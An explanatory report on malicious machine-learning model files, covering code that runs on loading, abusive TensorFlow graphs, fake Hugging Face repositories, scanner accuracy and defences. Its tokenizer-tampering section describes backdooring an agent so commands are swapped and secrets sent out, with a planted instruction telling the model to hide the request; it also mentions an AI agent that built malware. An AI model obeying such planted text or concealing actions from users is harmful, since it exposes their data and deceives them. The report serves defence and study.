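HiddenLayer often sums up its research as "models are code". If that is right, downloading a model calls for as much caution as downloading a program from a stranger. The company set out the claim in *Machine Learning Models are Code* (2023), a post about Keras and TensorFlow, two libraries for building neural networks.

The idea of treating models as executable code was already several years old when HiddenLayer published its post. By November 2019, TensorFlow's developers had written in their security policy that models "are programs, and need to be treated as such from a security perspective". HiddenLayer quoted a later version of this policy. Six weeks before HiddenLayer's post, an independent blogger had made the same point in *On malicious models* (2023), explaining that people tend to think of a model as a pure function, which turns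 an input into an output and does nothing else. HiddenLayer said it aimed to publicise attacks that few people knew about.

The claim that models are executable code can mean that some model files run code when loaded, that a computational graph is itself a kind of program, or that a model comes with scripts and settings that can cause harm. Some of these claims are better supported than others.

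### Files that run code on loading

Pickle files can run code on loading, and HiddenLayer's 2023 post showed that Keras files in the older HDF5 format can too. Keras builds networks from layers, and one type, the Lambda layer, lets a developer use any Python function as a layer. HDF5 stores the compiled function in the saved model. HiddenLayer added a Lambda layer to an existing model. Loading the model was enough to run the function, which displayed a message that someone had hijacked the model.

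The researchers also found a Keras file named "exploit.h5" on VirusTotal, which someone in Russia had uploaded on Christmas Day 2022. Its Lambda layer only displayed the word "INFECTED", and HiddenLayer thought a researcher had probably uploaded the file to test antivirus products.

Keras later introduced a "safe mode" that blocks Lambda layers, and a new format that describes the model in JSON, a plain-text data format. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reported three ways to run code despite safe mode. In one, Keras did not properly check which Python functions the JSON description named. In another, it ignored the safe mode setting without warning when loading an HDF5 file. The paper also reported three flaws in Skops, a format that Hugging Face introduced for models made with the scikit-learn library. The developers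 fixed all six flaws.

During these discussions, Google's security team told the researchers that a truly safe mode for this kind of loading was not possible in Python and that "models are code". Google's agreement matters because HiddenLayer sells a scanner, and especially because Google was admitting a limitation of software it supports.

Digregorio and colleagues concluded that no file format can guarantee safe loading and that people must treat shared models as code, but they left testing safetensors for future work. Keras builds working Python objects from a description, so it needs rules for which functions to trust. Loading a safetensors file requires no such rules. HiddenLayer wrote in 2024 that, to the best of its knowledge, safetensors is safe to load.

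A file of numbers can still cause harm if the user's own program uses them unsafely. TensorFlow's current policy gives the example of a program that uses a stored value to decide which file to open. But the weakness is then in the program, and few programs use a model's weights this way.

### A graph as a limited program

A computational graph can reasonably be called a program, because it specifies which calculations the computer does. Its possible effects on the computer depend on the format. ONNX allows a limited set of predefined operations, so Digregorio and colleagues think an ONNX file is unlikely to be able to run arbitrary code. HiddenLayer's ShadowLogic backdoors, for example, changed only a model's answers.

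TensorFlow graphs are more powerful because they can include operations that read and write files. HiddenLayer built one model that returned the contents of a file on the computer instead of a prediction, and another that created a file when it ran. The company noted that an attacker could replace a program in the same way and wait for someone to run it, though it did not report doing so.

HiddenLayer reported the issue to Google, which decided it was not severe enough to track as a security bug and advised users to run untrusted models in a sandbox (an isolated environment). HiddenLayer replied that not everyone would do this, and that an attacker could still steal or alter any valuable data inside the sandbox. The two companies agreed on what TensorFlow could do but disagreed about who was responsible for protecting users. Under TensorFlow's current policy, using an untrusted model is equivalent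 to running untrusted code.

Independent researchers extended the attack in *My model is malware to you* (2025). Their version, TensorAbuse, misuses TensorFlow's legitimate functions. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) tested a new detection tool on four versions of TensorAbuse, which exposed the computer's internet address, leaked files, ran code and opened a command line. A malicious graph can therefore take over a computer through TensorFlow, but probably not through ONNX.

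### Scripts and settings that come with a model

Besides the model itself, a model repository usually holds a description and settings, and sometimes scripts. On 7 May 2026 HiddenLayer found malware in a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attacker copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's real documentation. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script.

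The script contained a dummy model and fake training output, so it looked like an ordinary loading program. It then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site, which let the attacker change the attack without touching the repository. On Windows, the command installed malware that took screenshots and stole browser passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and Discord account data. On Linux and macOS, the command failed without an error message.

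The Open-OSS/privacy-filter repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considered these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names following one of two predictable patterns. The company did not report how many people ran the script. It found six more repositories, under another account, that contained a nearly identical script. Hugging Face removed Open-OSS/privacy-filter after HiddenLayer reported it.

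This was clearly a criminal attack on a live hub, unlike the ambiguous files from 2022 and 2023. The victim only had to run a script, so the attack did not depend on anything special about AI models. The same trick works on any site where people share software, and HiddenLayer found signs of a possible link to a campaign on npm, a hub for JavaScript code.

HiddenLayer's other finding that month, *Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, 2026), does involve the model. A language model outputs ID numbers, and a tokenizer turns them into text by looking up each one in a vocabulary. Divyanshu changed the text for a single number in the vocabulary of Microsoft's Phi-4. The weights and the numbers the model output stayed the same, but the tokenizer now turned one of those numbers into different text.

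Divyanshu demonstrated three such changes, all aimed at agents. The first redirected the agent's web requests, as the earlier ShadowLogic backdoor had done. The second turned a command to list the files in a folder into one that deleted a file. The third added a request every time the model used a tool. In one version, the added request sent access keys and other secrets from the computer to an outside server. The server's reply contained an instruction to the model not to mention the request.

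The method works on safetensors and ONNX models, whose vocabulary is in a separate text file. It also works on models in GGUF, a popular format for running language models on personal computers that keeps the vocabulary inside the model file. Divyanshu argues that the change would survive fine-tuning, because fine-tuning does not rebuild the vocabulary. This is plausible, but the post does not include a test of it.

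These were laboratory demonstrations, with no reported success rates or known victims. The most serious ones need an agent with permission to run commands. In the file-deletion test, the model's reply named the substituted command, so an attentive user could have noticed it. Others have also identified the weakness. NVIDIA has described how an attacker could edit a tokenizer file, and Divyanshu acknowledges other earlier work.

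In November 2026 a researcher found attackers using another part of a model's package, the chat template, which sets out how software arranges a conversation before passing it to the model. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reported five malicious models in a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a Windows program for remotely controlling a computer at the end of GGUF files, and later changed the template so that the model would display a command that unpacked the program. The five models had 2,428 downloads. The title describes these as victims, but someone could download a model without ever running the command. Faisal (2026) reported in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that Hugging Face had disabled the models.

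That same month, JFrog found fake models whose settings files pointed to malicious Python scripts, which ran if the user allowed code from the repository to run. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), an AI agent had built the models and infected its own machine while testing the first one. Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

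### How common are malicious models?

Ali and Case ran 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and watched what each did to the computer. They found 41 malicious models, about one in 2,600. They found none among 30,000 models from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle, two other hubs. MalHug, an earlier study they cite, found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000 on Hugging Face.

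Ali and Case described only two of the 41 as real-world malware, so many of the others may have been tests or demonstrations. One was presented as a version of the Qwen2 language model, but its model file was only 10.2 kB instead of about 300 MB. Loading it opened a connection that gave an attacker control of the command line. It had 108 downloads in three days, and none of the hub's scanners detected it. The other model collected information about the computer and sent it to outside servers.

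The true number is probably higher than 41. Ali and Case checked 10,000 of the models with four other scanners and examined the results by hand. They confirmed eight malicious models, only five of which their own tool had found. The tool can also miss an attack that needs a particular input or needs a person to follow instructions, as in the Open-OSS case.

### How reliable are the scanners?

Hugging Face uses a free tool called PickleScan to check pickle files. It detected 23 of the 41 malicious models, or 56%, while the best of the four scanners detected 93%. This comparison favours Ali and Case's own tool, because that tool found the 41 models. On an older collection of 84 malicious files, PickleScan detected 79 and their tool only 47, mostly because many of the files did nothing harmful when they ran.

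False alarms are also common. In the sample of 10,000, the four scanners together flagged 565 models, of which only eight were malicious. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, or 25.1%. These included all 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" in their survey of popular repositories. People who see many false alarms may start to ignore accurate warnings.

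In 2025 JFrog disclosed three critical flaws in PickleScan that could let malicious files through. The tool's maintainers fixed them in September, about two months after JFrog reported them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PickleScan Vulnerabilities Expose AI Model Supply Chains*.

Hugging Face also uses other scanners and shows users an overall result. With the company's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded demonstrations of the six flaws they had found, several weeks after the flaws became public. Hugging Face labelled three "unsafe" and two "safe", and one scan never finished. The two "safe" files were in the Skops format, which none of the scanners supported. Hugging Face also labelled Keras models with a harmless Lambda layer "unsafe".

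A "safe" label on an unchecked file is worse than no label, because people rely on it. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, and 39 said a hub with security scanning would make them more comfortable loading a model. Turning on Keras's safe mode reduced the number worried about malicious code from 44 to eight. The survey was small, and the researchers recruited people through social media and personal contacts, so the exact figures may not apply to users in general.

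### Do safe formats already solve most of the problem?

There is a good case that, if current trends continue, models that run code on loading should become a problem mainly for people with old files or old software. All 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found were in formats that can run code, and none were in safetensors. Even developers who care little about security have a reason to switch to safetensors, because its files load much faster (around 100 times faster on an ordinary processor, according to EleutherAI). PyTorch now restricts what pickle files can do by default. Scanners catch many of the remaining malicious files, and Hugging Face has removed several malicious repositories soon after researchers reported them.

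But old files are slow to disappear. In *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025) studied 1,032 repositories that were older than safetensors and still active in 2024. Of those that added a safetensors copy, 98.7% kept the old files. In 2025 *PickleBall* reported that 21% of models with at least 1,000 monthly downloads were available only as pickle, and that people downloaded these models more than 400 million times a month.

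Casey and colleagues also looked at 43,596 pull requests from Hugging Face's conversion tool. By August 2024, model owners had accepted only 13.9% and left 83.5% open. This is evidence against HiddenLayer's belief that owners widely accepted the tool's pull requests without question. In the few pull requests with a real discussion, a common concern was whether the converted file worked properly.

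HiddenLayer has long argued that people should scan a model before they do anything with it. Its more important reply to the case for safe formats is in *Tokenizer Tampering*, where Divyanshu correctly points out that a model's vocabulary can be malicious even when its weights and graph are clean. The Open-OSS attack shows that criminals already use the files around a model. But a safetensors file is still not executable. A sensible rule is to treat a whole repository as untrusted software and a safetensors file on its own as untrusted data, which is safe to open, although the model may give wrong or manipulated answers.

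### Which defences work against which attacks?

| Defence | Code that runs on loading | Malicious graph | Malicious scripts, settings or vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-only format | Prevents it | Leaves the graph out, so the user must get it from a trusted source | No protection |
| Isolation | Limits the damage | Limits access to files and the internet, but not wrong answers | Limits what scripts and agents can do |
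| Signature | Reveals later changes | Reveals later changes | Reveals later changes if it covers every file |
| Scanning | Catches many known attacks | Can flag suspicious operations | Catches some scripts, but may not check the vocabulary |
| Review of accompanying files | Little help | Little help | Can reveal scripts and altered text |

Isolation works well only if the isolated machine holds nothing worth stealing, which was not true of Hugging Face's conversion service or the systems that attackers entered in July 2026. An agent is also harder to isolate because it may need internet access and permission to run commands. Its owner can still limit which sites it contacts and which commands it runs.

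A signature shows who published a set of files and whether anyone has changed them since. Divyanshu recommends signing the whole model package, because a signature on the weights alone would not reveal a change to the vocabulary. But a signature does not show that the publisher is honest. The Open-OSS attacker could have signed the fake repository, and the signature would have helped only users who checked whether it belonged to OpenAI.

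Scanning is a useful first filter, especially for pickle files, but a clean result is weak evidence when the scanner does not support the format. TensorFlow's developers write that there are currently no good ways to detect malicious models, and recommend a sandbox instead. Ali and Case ran models and watched their behaviour, which avoids some false alarms and took a median of 12.3 seconds per model.

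Reviewing the files that accompany a model is the most direct defence against tampered text. Comparing a vocabulary with the original publisher's copy would reveal the kind of change Divyanshu made. Scripts are harder to judge. The Open-OSS attacker, for example, disguised one as an ordinary loading program. Users can often avoid running a repository's scripts by loading a safetensors model through a standard library.
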